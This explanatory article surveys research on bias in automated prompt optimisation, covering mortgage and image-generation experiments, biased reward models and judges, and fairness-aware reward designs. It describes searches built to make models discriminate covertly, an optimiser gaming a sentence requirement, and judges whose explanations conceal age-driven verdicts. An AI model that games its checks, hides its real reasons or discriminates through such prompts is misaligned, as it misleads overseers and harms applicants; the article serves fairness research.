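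These groups are datasets, not groups of people. The comparison also didn't include a seed prompt, so a prompt tuned on Flipkart reviews may still have improved on the seed prompt for Yelp reviews. But a similar problem could arise between groups of people. If most of the examples in a search come from people who write in one way, the prompt may fit their language and work less well for others. Li and colleagues had a case like this in mind, in which a company starts to receive reviews from customers with different linguistic habits. Their remedy labels the new customers' reviews by a vote among the outputs of several prompts, then runs the search on the old and new reviews together.

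#### Other comparisons by group

Marchenko and Somov compared seed and optimised prompts across groups of people, using online comments that mention any of eight identities. But their optimisers chose prompts by a score that gave extra weight to the worst-off identities, so the searches took fairness into account.

One optimised prompt greatly changed how the model treated comments that mention Black people, but the average score hid the change. The model correctly passed 75% of the harmless comments, up from 53% under the seed prompt, and caught 61% of the toxic ones, down from 82%. The average of the two rates stayed at 68%. A website using the optimised prompt would wrongly remove fewer comments about Black people but leave more abuse of them in place.

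People can also choose a prompting strategy without any search. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made diagnoses under three strategies. Basic prompts led to ten statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or sex. Self-consistency, usually a majority vote over several attempts, led to four. Asking for step-by-step reasoning led to none, though the number of significant differences is a poor measure of their size.

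### Searches that looked for bias

The search loop can optimise any reward that a program can calculate. It normally finds accurate prompts, but if the reward is the size of the gap between groups, it finds biased ones. Researchers use such searches to test how easily someone could make a model discriminate, and to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

#### Mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, ratio of loan to property value and county, but one had a name associated with White Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. The model could answer only "approve" or "deny".

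Under a prompt that simply described the task, the model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It gave different decisions in 22 pairs, approving only the application with the White-associated name in 12 and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

They then ran four searches for a prompt that would open a racial gap. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the candidates. In each round it saw earlier prompts with their scores, along with types of applicant for whom the best prompt so far had produced no gap. The reward was

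$$\text{reward} = (\bar{\pi}_W - \bar{\pi}_B) - 0.15\,\big|\bar{\pi}_W - \bar{\pi}_W^{\,0}\big|$$

where the two terms in the first bracket are the average probabilities of approval for White-associated and Black-associated names under the candidate prompt, and the last term is the average for White-associated names under the ordinary prompt. The second part of the formula discourages prompts that change how the model treats applicants with White-associated names. The penalty is mild: a shift of 10 percentage points in their approval costs only 1.5 points of reward.

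Each search lasted seven rounds and tried a few dozen prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann tested the two best prompts from each search on 500 pairs with names and financial details that the search had not used, and reported the better one.

| Prompt | Approval, White-associated names | Approval, Black-associated names | Gap, percentage points | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27.27% | 27.13% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
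| Search 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27.6 | 0.27 |
| Search 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 21.6 | 0.11 |
| Search 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 7.8 | 0.50 |
| Search 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 1.8 | 0.91 |

None of the four prompts mentions race or openly asks for discrimination. When Tripathy and Buckmann asked Gemma directly to deny mortgages to Black applicants, it refused. The prompts that worked asked the model to favour applicants who resembled the lender's most reliable past borrowers.

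The two prompts with the largest gaps also told the model to treat the applicant's name as part of the evidence. Few lenders would accept that instruction if they read the prompt, which affects how likely an ordinary search is to find something similar. The third prompt didn't mention names but asked about professional background, which the applications didn't describe, so the model may have guessed it from the name. The fourth asked the model to look harder at applicants who seemed unfamiliar, and its gap was nine approvals in 500 pairs. That gap could be partly luck, because the same 500 pairs were also used to choose which of the two finalists to report.

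Each search began from seven prompts, six of which already tried to draw out bias indirectly, for example by telling the model not to correct for differences between groups. The gap therefore reflects the prompt writers' skill as well as the search.

#### Race inside the model

To explain how new instructions could create such a gap in a model that had seemed fair, Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the model still represents race internally and has learned to keep it from affecting its answers.

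A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer works on. Tripathy and Buckmann took the hidden state at the point where the model was about to answer, subtracted the one for the White-associated name from the one for the Black-associated name, and averaged over all N pairs:

$$\mu^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{l}_{i,B} - h^{l}_{i,W}\big)$$

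where h is the hidden state and l the layer. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Some difference is inevitable when the text differs. But when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, the average difference was much smaller, so it reflects more than a change of name.

They then tested whether the difference could affect decisions by adding a multiple of it to the model's hidden states as it processed an application, a technique called activation steering. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names. They pushed the hidden states for these applications towards those for Black-associated names. In some of the middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Pushing the other way rarely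 turned a denial into an approval. Steering later layers had little effect, which fits the idea that the model no longer uses the information by that stage.

The strongest steering vector was 40 times the average difference. That difference is about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so the vector was roughly 40% of that size, far more than any change of name would cause. Steering shows that the information can change a decision when amplified, but not that it affects decisions under the ordinary prompt. The nearly equal approval rates suggest that it doesn't.

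The results also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B treated the two sets of names equally under the ordinary prompt, and in both models the internal difference grew through the layers. In Qwen, however, steering mainly overturned approvals for Black-associated names, the reverse of what happened in Gemma. In Llama, steering disrupted the answers too much to give a clear result.

An internal difference is also a poor guide to what a model will do. *Fair on the Surface?* reports the opposite intervention, removing the direction in the hidden states that separates women from men. In Qwen3-32B, this cut the internal difference to about an eighth of its original size, but the difference between the two lists of films rose from 0.359 to 0.764. The prompt searches are more direct evidence for Gemma because they changed only the instructions and measured the model's decisions.

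#### Image generators

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for ordinary-sounding prompts that lead an image generator to show mostly one gender or race. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, has a language model write a prompt a word or part of a word at a time. It keeps the versions that score highest on

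$$J(a,s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A=a \mid s, z_i)\Big)$$

where s is the prompt, a the target group and z a random starting point for an image. The first term is high when the language model finds the text natural. The second is high when the images are likely to show the target group, as judged by a classifier that reads the image generator's internal activations. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

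Plitsis and colleagues instructed the language model not to reveal the target group and discarded prompts that did. They tested the rest on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias, one by retraining part of the model and the other by adjusting its activations during image generation. The table gives the share of images that a separate classifier labelled male.

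| Source of the prompts | Original model | Retrained version | Version adjusted while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search for male images, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The retrained version looks balanced with the prompts people wrote, most of which follow a fixed pattern naming an occupation, but it leans towards men when prompts contain more detail. The search added little there, because simply asking a language model for subtly biased prompts gave almost the same result. The search added much more for the version adjusted while running, raising the share from 46% to 67%.

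The search didn't always succeed. When Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that favour women, the share of images showing women from the retrained version reached 42%, below the 51% from prompts that people wrote. When they searched for prompts that favour White people, the share showing White people from that version was 40%, below the 48% from the language model's ordinary prompts.

Many of the phrases that add bias look innocuous. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Describing an artist as "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%. Words about technology and thought were generally associated with men, and words about crafts, gardens and warmth with women.

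### Would an ordinary search choose such prompts?

If the labels were sound, a search that optimises for accuracy would usually have reason to reject the most biased mortgage prompt. Two applications with the same finances should get the same answer, so the model makes a mistake whenever it approves one and denies the other. A gap of 27.6 percentage points means that at least 138 of the 500 pairs contained a mistake. The prompt's accuracy over the 1,000 decisions therefore could not exceed 86.2%, and a fair prompt could be more accurate.

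That protection disappears if the labels come from prejudiced loan officers, as in the example of career breaks. It is also weaker in real data, where matched pairs are rare and the names may correlate with real differences in income or credit history. Tripathy and Buckmann didn't score their prompts against any record of correct decisions, so we don't know how accurate the prompts were.

Even perfect labels would not protect image prompts from added bias, because a picture of a scientist has no correct gender. A search for more attractive or more detailed images could add "with intense focus" to a prompt without lowering its score, even if the phrase changed the balance between men and women. Such searches could plausibly shift that balance by accident, but Plitsis and colleagues tested only searches designed to shift it.

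The deliberate searches suggest that large gaps cannot always be found. One of the four mortgage searches found almost no gap, although it rewarded larger gaps and began from human-written prompts meant to encourage bias. A search that did not reward the gap would presumably find a large one less often, unless something about the task favoured biased wording, such as prejudiced records or a scoring set with few people from one group.

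The film experiment tested a neutral search only once, on a task where gender barely affected the quality of the results to begin with. None of these studies optimised prompts for accuracy alone on loans, hiring or similar decisions and compared the gap between groups before and after. The typical size and direction of any unintended change in bias are therefore unknown.

In the mortgage experiment, Gemma's weights were the same under all five prompts, and only the instructions changed. A fairness test of the seed prompt is therefore weak evidence of how fair the optimised prompt is, so a developer needs to repeat the test after optimisation.

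## What happens when the scorer guiding the search is biased?

Optimising prompts for accuracy requires examples with known answers, which developers often don't have. Labels are slow and costly to collect, and some tasks, such as replying to a customer, have no single right answer. Developers can instead use a language model as a judge, or a reward model, which learns to score outputs, usually from people's choices between pairs of them. In either case, if the scorer gives higher marks to one group's dialect, opinions or appearance, the search tends to select prompts that produce more of it.

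*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind, in which a language model compared the outputs of two prompts at a time and the prompt that beat the most rivals won. The search found better prompts than other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a geometry task, however, the judge was only slightly better than chance at picking the right answer, and the search settled on prompts that ranked between sixth and eighth of 20 for accuracy. A stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, made far fewer mistakes.

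Making many comparisons partly cancels out a judge's random mistakes, but not a steady preference for one group's way of writing. When that preference puts the wrong prompt ahead, extra comparisons only make the search more likely to select it.

### Why more search can make it worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for a different bias, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. One of their results covers a simple procedure: draw N candidates at random from the same source and keep the one with the highest score. They apply it to a model's answers, but the same mathematics holds for prompts. Let g be 1 if a candidate has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of candidates that score no higher than it does. Then

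$$P(g=1 \text{ for the winner}) - P(g=1 \text{ for a random candidate}) = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when high-scoring candidates have the feature more often than others. As N grows, the power N − 1 shrinks the weight of all but the highest scores, so the winner is more likely to come from the top of the ranking.

Suppose that 20% of the prompts an optimiser model writes tell the task model to use formal, standard English. The scorer gives that style higher scores, so half of the top-scoring tenth of prompts contain the instruction. Assume the instruction is spread evenly within that tenth and within the remaining nine tenths. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate contains it is then 20% with one candidate, 38% with ten and 50% with fifty.

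More search does not always strengthen the feature. A long search can reverse the effect of a short one if the few very best prompts lack the feature. A search also cannot select a feature that no candidate has. The formula leaves out that real optimisers also write new prompts based on earlier winners. This rewriting could make the effect larger, because later candidates would often copy the instruction.

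Prompt optimisers sometimes raise the score without doing what the user asked. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised prompts that set requirements such as a minimum number of sentences. An existing optimiser, TextGrad, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which made the output more likely to pass but was not what the user had requested. A language model that checked for such tricks flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own method. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the comparison is more informative than the exact rates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of reward models, similarly describes how the score can keep rising while the quality falls when one model repeatedly judges another's work.

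### Which groups do language reward models favour?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on data from more than 1,500 people around the world, who had rated several answers to their own questions and reported nine personal attributes. For every pair of answers, Li and colleagues checked whether the reward model and the person preferred the same one. If α(s) is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with people in group s, the gap for an attribute is

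$$\Delta_{\text{agreement}} = \max_{s,\,s'} \big|\alpha(s) - \alpha(s')\big|$$

The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for six of the attributes.

| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap | Average gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 8 |
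| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The gap is the difference between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, so it tends to be larger for attributes with many small groups, such as religion. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but the largest of the nine models had the widest gap for religion.

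They also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33 and those written as a Muslim −7.08. Answers written as a White person averaged −5.47 and those written as an Indigenous person −6.33. A search using this scorer could favour prompts that make the task model sound secular and White. But GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so the scores may partly reflect how well it imitates each group.

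Audits also differ on which groups reward models favour. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys and found that they most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view did not remove their biases.

#### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They translated 1,843 questions, along with a better and a worse answer to each, from mainstream English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant.

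In one case, the better answer to the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was a refusal. A reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translated version it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

When given a question in African American Language, all 17 models also scored a mainstream reply above the same reply in the dialect. A prompt search that used one of them would therefore tend to favour an instruction to write in mainstream English, whoever the user was. Some speakers might not mind, since Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it gives the search a less reliable measure of which prompts serve these users well.

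The evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower is weaker, because the translation rules can produce unnatural text. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. This test is also limited, because the pairs were mostly social media posts, which the models scored without an accompanying question.

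### What happened when images were the output

The audits measure what scorers favour, but they don't run a search. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, did both, with image generators. These programs start from random noise and turn it into a picture that fits a prompt. The experiment searched for noise that would give a high-scoring picture:

$$\varepsilon^{\star} = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\; R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

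where ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the generator and R the reward model. The prompt and the generator's weights stayed fixed. A prompt search would hold the other parts fixed and change p, so the experiment supports the argument about prompts only by analogy.

The researchers optimised images from three generators against five scorers. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's preferences between images. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, and Aesthetic predicts how attractive an image is. For comparison, the researchers also used a simple formula based on the amount of fine detail in the image, with no training data. Each run took 100 steps.

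#### Sexualised images of women

The prompts asked for ordinary scenes, such as a full-body photo of a woman riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the strongest effect of the five scorers.

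#### Loss of racial diversity

For this test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation but not a race. They first found noise that produced people of different races, then optimised it. The table shows how many of the people appeared White afterwards.

| Scorer | Black at the start | Asian at the start | Latino at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
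| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| Aesthetic | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Fine-detail formula | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

When the search maximised the HPS score, 99.1% of the people first shown as White stayed White. When it minimised the score, only 23.6% of the Black people became White, so the change depended largely on whether the search was raising or lowering the score. PickScore had the worst effect on images of women, but fewer Black people became White with it than with the fine-detail formula. A scorer may therefore pass a test for one bias and fail a test for another.

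The racial categories are approximate. A program assigned them by using a version of CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had stated their race. CLIP was also one of the scorers under test.

#### Stereotypes in the scores

In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. They replaced Aesthetic with VQAScore, which measures how well an image fits its description. The scorers tended to give higher ratings to whichever gender makes up most of an occupation's US workforce, but they still rated men higher in many occupations with a female majority. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people first even when the prompt described someone as "dishonest".

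Such biases may come partly from the preferences of the people who rate images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that scorers trained on human preferences also tend to favour attractive faces. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste, was less affected than others.

### Language models as judges

A language model acting as judge can have similar leanings even if it was not trained on a particular set of ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges' labels with those of human annotators and found that most judges agreed more closely with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. On the paper's scale, judges' agreement with White and Black annotators differed by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. Differences by gender were below 0.01.

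Reading the judge's explanations is a poor way to find such biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges changed their verdicts when a label gave the author's age, but almost never mentioned age in their explanations. Gender labels had no consistent effect. Testing the judge on pairs of texts that differ only in label or dialect would be more informative.

#### Balance between answer options

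Developers can also run a prompt search on the judge itself. An early method, ZEPO, came from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*. They noticed that small changes to a judge's instructions could make it choose answer A much more often than answer B, or the reverse. Over many randomly ordered pairs, a sound judge should choose each about half the time. ZEPO rewrites the instructions and keeps the version with the highest value of

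$$\text{fair}(I) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big|\frac{1}{J} - p_{I,j}\Big|$$

where I is the instruction, J the number of options and p the share of cases in which the judge chooses option j. A judge that chooses A 70% of the time scores −0.2, and one that chooses A half the time scores 0, the maximum. The search needs no labels.

It also made the judges more accurate, raising their average correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B.

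ZEPO defines "fairness" as balance between answer options, not between social groups. A judge that always prefers mainstream English to African American Language would still get a perfect fairness score if the mainstream answer were A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, because it would choose each option equally often.

### Is it enough to repair the scorer?

A biased scorer is hard to repair. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these faults. Developers can train reward models under fairness constraints, but even a perfectly fair scorer would not remove a bias in the task model.

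Suppose the lender's model refuses too many creditworthy women, and a judge scores how clearly the model's letters explain each decision. Even if the judge treats letters to men and women alike, the search will find a prompt that produces clearer letters, because the score does not reward changing who gets a loan.

A scorer that rates outputs one at a time also cannot detect an imbalance that appears only across many of them. If 95 of 100 pictures of doctors show men, each picture may still deserve full marks.

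The fine-detail formula in the image experiment is close to a neutral scorer, although *Bias at the End of the Score* warns that it may also be biased. Under this formula, a third of the people who began as Latino ended up White, while about a tenth of those who began as White ended up in another group. Some of these changes may be classification errors, especially as only 78 people began as Latino. But the generators were probably biased too, since 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images showed people who appeared White, even though the researchers had tried to create images for every group.

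Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model. A similar correction for gaps between groups could stop bias from growing, but the model would keep the bias it started with. To make a search reliably prefer prompts that reduce that bias, a developer has to measure the gap across many outputs and include it in the reward.

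## How is fairness written into the reward of a prompt search?

A fairness-aware reward combines a measure of task performance with a measure of how equally the model treats groups. The search loop stays the same, except that the scorer calculates both measures for each candidate prompt. A developer can merge the measures into one number, limit the gap between groups, score prompts only on the worst-off group, or keep the measures separate and let a person choose the prompt. The developer can also describe the gap in words to the optimiser model. These designs can lead to different prompts from the same measurements.

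### What data the reward needs

The scorer usually needs each person's group label to compute a group gap, but the task model doesn't. For example, a lender can leave sex off the application the model reads and still use it afterwards to compare approval rates. Some measures also require the correct answers.

| Measure | Group membership | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Needed | Not needed |
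| Equalised odds | Needed | Needed |
| Worst-group accuracy | Needed | Needed |
| Matched pairs | Not needed, if the developer can change the attribute or name in the text | Not needed |

The accuracy half of the reward needs correct answers too, unless the developer finds a substitute. In one experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues used the model's original answers instead. They tuned a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that the model reads in place of words, and penalised both departures from the original answers and the difference between men and women in the probability of a positive answer. This method needs no labels, but it treats the model's original mistakes as correct. It also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

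### Subtracting the gap from accuracy

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

$$R(p) = \text{Acc}(p) - \lambda\,G(p)$$

where p is a prompt, Acc its accuracy, G its group gap and λ a number that sets how much the gap counts. With λ = 0.5, the search will give up half a percentage point of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. Suppose the lender's search has produced three prompts, and the gap is the difference in approval rates between men and women.

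| | Accuracy | Gap | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.86 | 0.20 | **0.86** | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.83 | **0.79** | 0.75 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 | **0.76** |

The search selects Prompt 1 when λ is below 0.25, Prompt 2 when it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and Prompt 3 when it is higher. The right value of λ cannot be determined from the data. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which deals with training a model's weights, notes that such choices strongly affect the result and are often subjective.

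A weighted sum can also fail to select a reasonable compromise. Suppose Prompt 2 instead had an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.10. It would beat Prompt 1 only if λ were above 0.5, and Prompt 3 only if λ were below 0.375, so no value of λ would select it. Yet neither of the other prompts is better on both measures, since Prompt 1 has twice the gap and Prompt 3 is less accurate.

On a graph of accuracy against gap, the changed Prompt 2 lies just below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum never picks a point below that line. At a gap of 0.10, a prompt would need an accuracy of about 0.816 to reach the line. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in training classifiers, where, in the worst case, trying different weights yields only models that are best on a single objective.

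### Setting a limit on the gap

A developer can instead ask for the most accurate prompt whose gap stays within a limit τ:

$$p^{\star} = \arg\max_{p}\ \text{Acc}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(p) \le \tau$$

With a limit of 0.10, the search rejects Prompt 1 and picks the changed Prompt 2 over Prompt 3 because it is more accurate. A limit is easier to explain than λ, and a developer can sometimes take it from law or company policy. But there is no reward for narrowing the gap further once a prompt meets the limit, and the search needs some way to make progress while every prompt is still over it.

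*Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents GENSEC, a bandit algorithm, meaning one that divides a limited number of trials among options whose value is unknown. In each round, GENSEC tries the remaining prompts on some examples and estimates each prompt's main score and a second score that has to meet a requirement. It ranks the prompts that meet the requirement first, ordered by main score, and then the others, ordered by how close they come to meeting it. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next round's trials on the rest.

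Li and colleagues tested GENSEC on news summaries. They scored prompts mainly on how much the summaries overlapped with a reference summary, and required the summaries to be brief. A chosen prompt scored zero if it missed the brevity requirement by more than 10%. With 100 candidate prompts and an average of ten trials each, one version of GENSEC scored 0.147 on one dataset, while spreading the trials evenly scored 0.044. GENSEC assumes that at least one candidate meets the requirement, which may not be true when the requirement is a fairness limit.

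Strict limits can prevent a search from improving the prompt at all. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on prompts that stated requirements about format, citations, length and when to decline to answer. In one test, they rejected any optimised prompt that broke any requirement more often than the seed prompt did. On a set of questions that require combining several passages, this rule rejected all 21 candidates. The share of exactly correct answers therefore returned to the seed prompt's 19%, compared with 41% to 54% without the rule.

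Much of the trouble came from a cap on answer length. The optimised prompts led the model to reason first, and many answers hit the cap before reaching the required format. But the rule was also too sensitive to chance. In three runs, the seed prompt itself failed when Han and Kim retested it, because one or two answers had changed.

In a second test, every answer that broke a requirement scored zero. The seed prompt broke the format rule in more than 90% of its answers, so nearly all the scores were zero when the search began. One optimiser, MIPROv2, returned the seed prompt in all six runs. GEPA and TextGrad, which also tell the optimiser model what went wrong, found prompts that followed the format far more often, but lost 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy respectively. A fairness limit would probably work better with some margin for chance and a score that improves as a prompt gets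 closer to the limit.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on an instruction alone. In 61 of 63 cases, the key phrase of a requirement was still in the optimised prompt, but in 27 of those 61 the model broke the requirement more often than before optimisation. A line such as "treat all applicants equally" could likewise stay in the prompt but become less effective.

### Scoring the worst-off group

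The reward can also be worst-group accuracy. This design has no λ to choose, but with two groups it is a weighted sum in disguise. If Accₐ is the accuracy for group a, G the gap in accuracy and w the better-off group's share of the examples, then

$$R(p) = \min_{a}\ \text{Acc}_a(p) = \text{Acc}(p) - w\,G(p)$$

so λ is 0.5 for groups of equal size and 0.8 if four-fifths of the examples come from the better-off group.

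When a weighted sum penalises the accuracy gap and the penalty's weight, λ, is greater than the better-off group's share of the data, w, the reward rises if that group's accuracy falls. Suppose two groups of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 80%. With λ = 1, the reward is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. A prompt that lowers the first group to 80% and leaves the second unchanged scores 0.80, so the search chooses it. The worst-group score is 0.80 for both prompts, so it doesn't reward harming the first group, and average accuracy can break the tie. A penalty on the approval gap has a similar problem, because refusing more men closes that gap as effectively as approving more women.

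### Leaving the choice to a person

A prompt is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is better on one objective without being worse on another. All three prompts in the example qualify, including the changed Prompt 2. A search can return every such prompt and let a person compare them before deciding how to trade accuracy against fairness. Cherepanova and colleagues selected their prompts from such a set.

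Other prompt searches use the same idea for different aims. *MOPrompt* (2025) trades accuracy against prompt length, and on one sentiment task it matched the best accuracy, 0.97, with 31% fewer tokens. *MO-CAPO* (2026) trades performance against cost. *MAGE* (2026), which also counts prompt length as an objective, found the set of little use with three candidates per round, because their accuracy barely differed, but informative with five.

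### Telling the optimiser model about the gap

A single fairness score can show that a prompt is unfair, but not which group the task model favours. Written feedback can include that information. In the search by Cherepanova and colleagues, the task description stayed fixed, and the optimiser model rewrote only one sentence about fairness at the end of it. In each round, the optimiser received the fairest sentence so far and two earlier ones chosen at random, with the results of each. One sentence was an instruction to assign high incomes to women and men with equal probability. The feedback on it gave a parity ratio of 0.66 and showed that the task model had classed 23% of women and 35% of men as high earners.

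The optimiser model then had to interpret the figures, work out what to change and write a short new sentence very different from the earlier ones. The search ran for 100 rounds, with the same language model in both roles. Calculating the rates by sex requires knowing each person's sex but not the correct answers. The researchers considered accuracy only when they chose among the finished prompts.

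### How noisy is the gap?

A search needs to tell a fairer prompt from a lucky one, and group gaps are hard to measure precisely. If q is a group's approval rate and n the number of people in it, the standard error of the gap, its typical error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1} + \frac{q_2(1-q_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 50 people in each group and approval near 50%, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.10, as large as the limit in the example. A prompt with a true gap of 0.08 would appear to break the limit about 46% of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.20 would appear to meet it about 16% of the time. Even a prompt with no true gap would show a gap of 0.08 on average, because the measure counts a difference in either direction as positive.

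The developer would need 1,250 people in each group to bring the standard error down to 0.02. Equalised odds is even noisier because each of its rates covers only part of a group. If half of the 50 people in each group would repay, the standard error of the gap in true positive rates is about 0.14. Matched pairs are less noisy. If changing the name changes the decision in a tenth of 50 pairs, the standard error is about 0.045.

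A search makes the problem worse by testing many prompts and keeping the best. If the errors were independent, about one in ten prompts with a true gap of 0.10 would have a measured gap of 0.02 or less. Testing every prompt on the same people makes the comparison between prompts more reliable, but the chosen prompt's measured gap will still tend to be smaller than its true gap. The final check on unused examples should therefore measure the gap as well as accuracy.

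Small batches can also leave out a group. If a group makes up a fifth of the examples, about one in nine batches of ten will contain nobody from it. Du and colleagues addressed this problem in training classifiers by averaging the fairness signal over successive batches. In GENSEC's test, each prompt had at most ten trials on average. Ten trials may be enough to judge brevity, since every summary has a length, but with five people from each group, the standard error of an approval gap would be about 0.32.

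Optimisers that use reinforcement learning face a further difficulty, because they score answers individually and a gap between groups can only be measured across several answers. *PRL*, for example, rewards each answer for being correct and in the right format, then averages over the batch. The developer can compute the gap once for the whole batch, or find a substitute that applies to single answers. *DSO* (2025) uses such a substitute, although it adjusts a model's internal activations instead of searching for prompts. It rewards or penalises each answer about an occupation according to whether the answer follows or goes against the gender stereotype.

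### What happens when objectives conflict

Researchers have tested prompt searches with several objectives, mostly on writing tasks and without measuring social bias. The results show how a search can favour one objective at the expense of another.

*MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which a small model learned to write prompts for turning modern English into Shakespearean English. The output was meant to keep the original meaning, match the style and sound positive. The table shows the scores when the reward averaged these three objectives and when it multiplied them.

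| Reward | Meaning | Style | Positive tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| Product of the three | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 |

The averaged reward produced convincing Shakespearean style but preserved meaning poorly. Multiplying the scores gave a better balance, because a very low score on one objective makes the whole product low. On German-to-English translation, the two rewards gave almost the same results, so the advantage of multiplying depends on how much the objectives conflict.

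A similar reward for the lender would be accuracy × (1 − gap). Prompts 1, 2 and 3, in their original form, would score 0.688, 0.7636 and 0.7644, so the search would narrowly pick Prompt 3. Like λ, the product sets a trade-off between accuracy and the gap, but less visibly.

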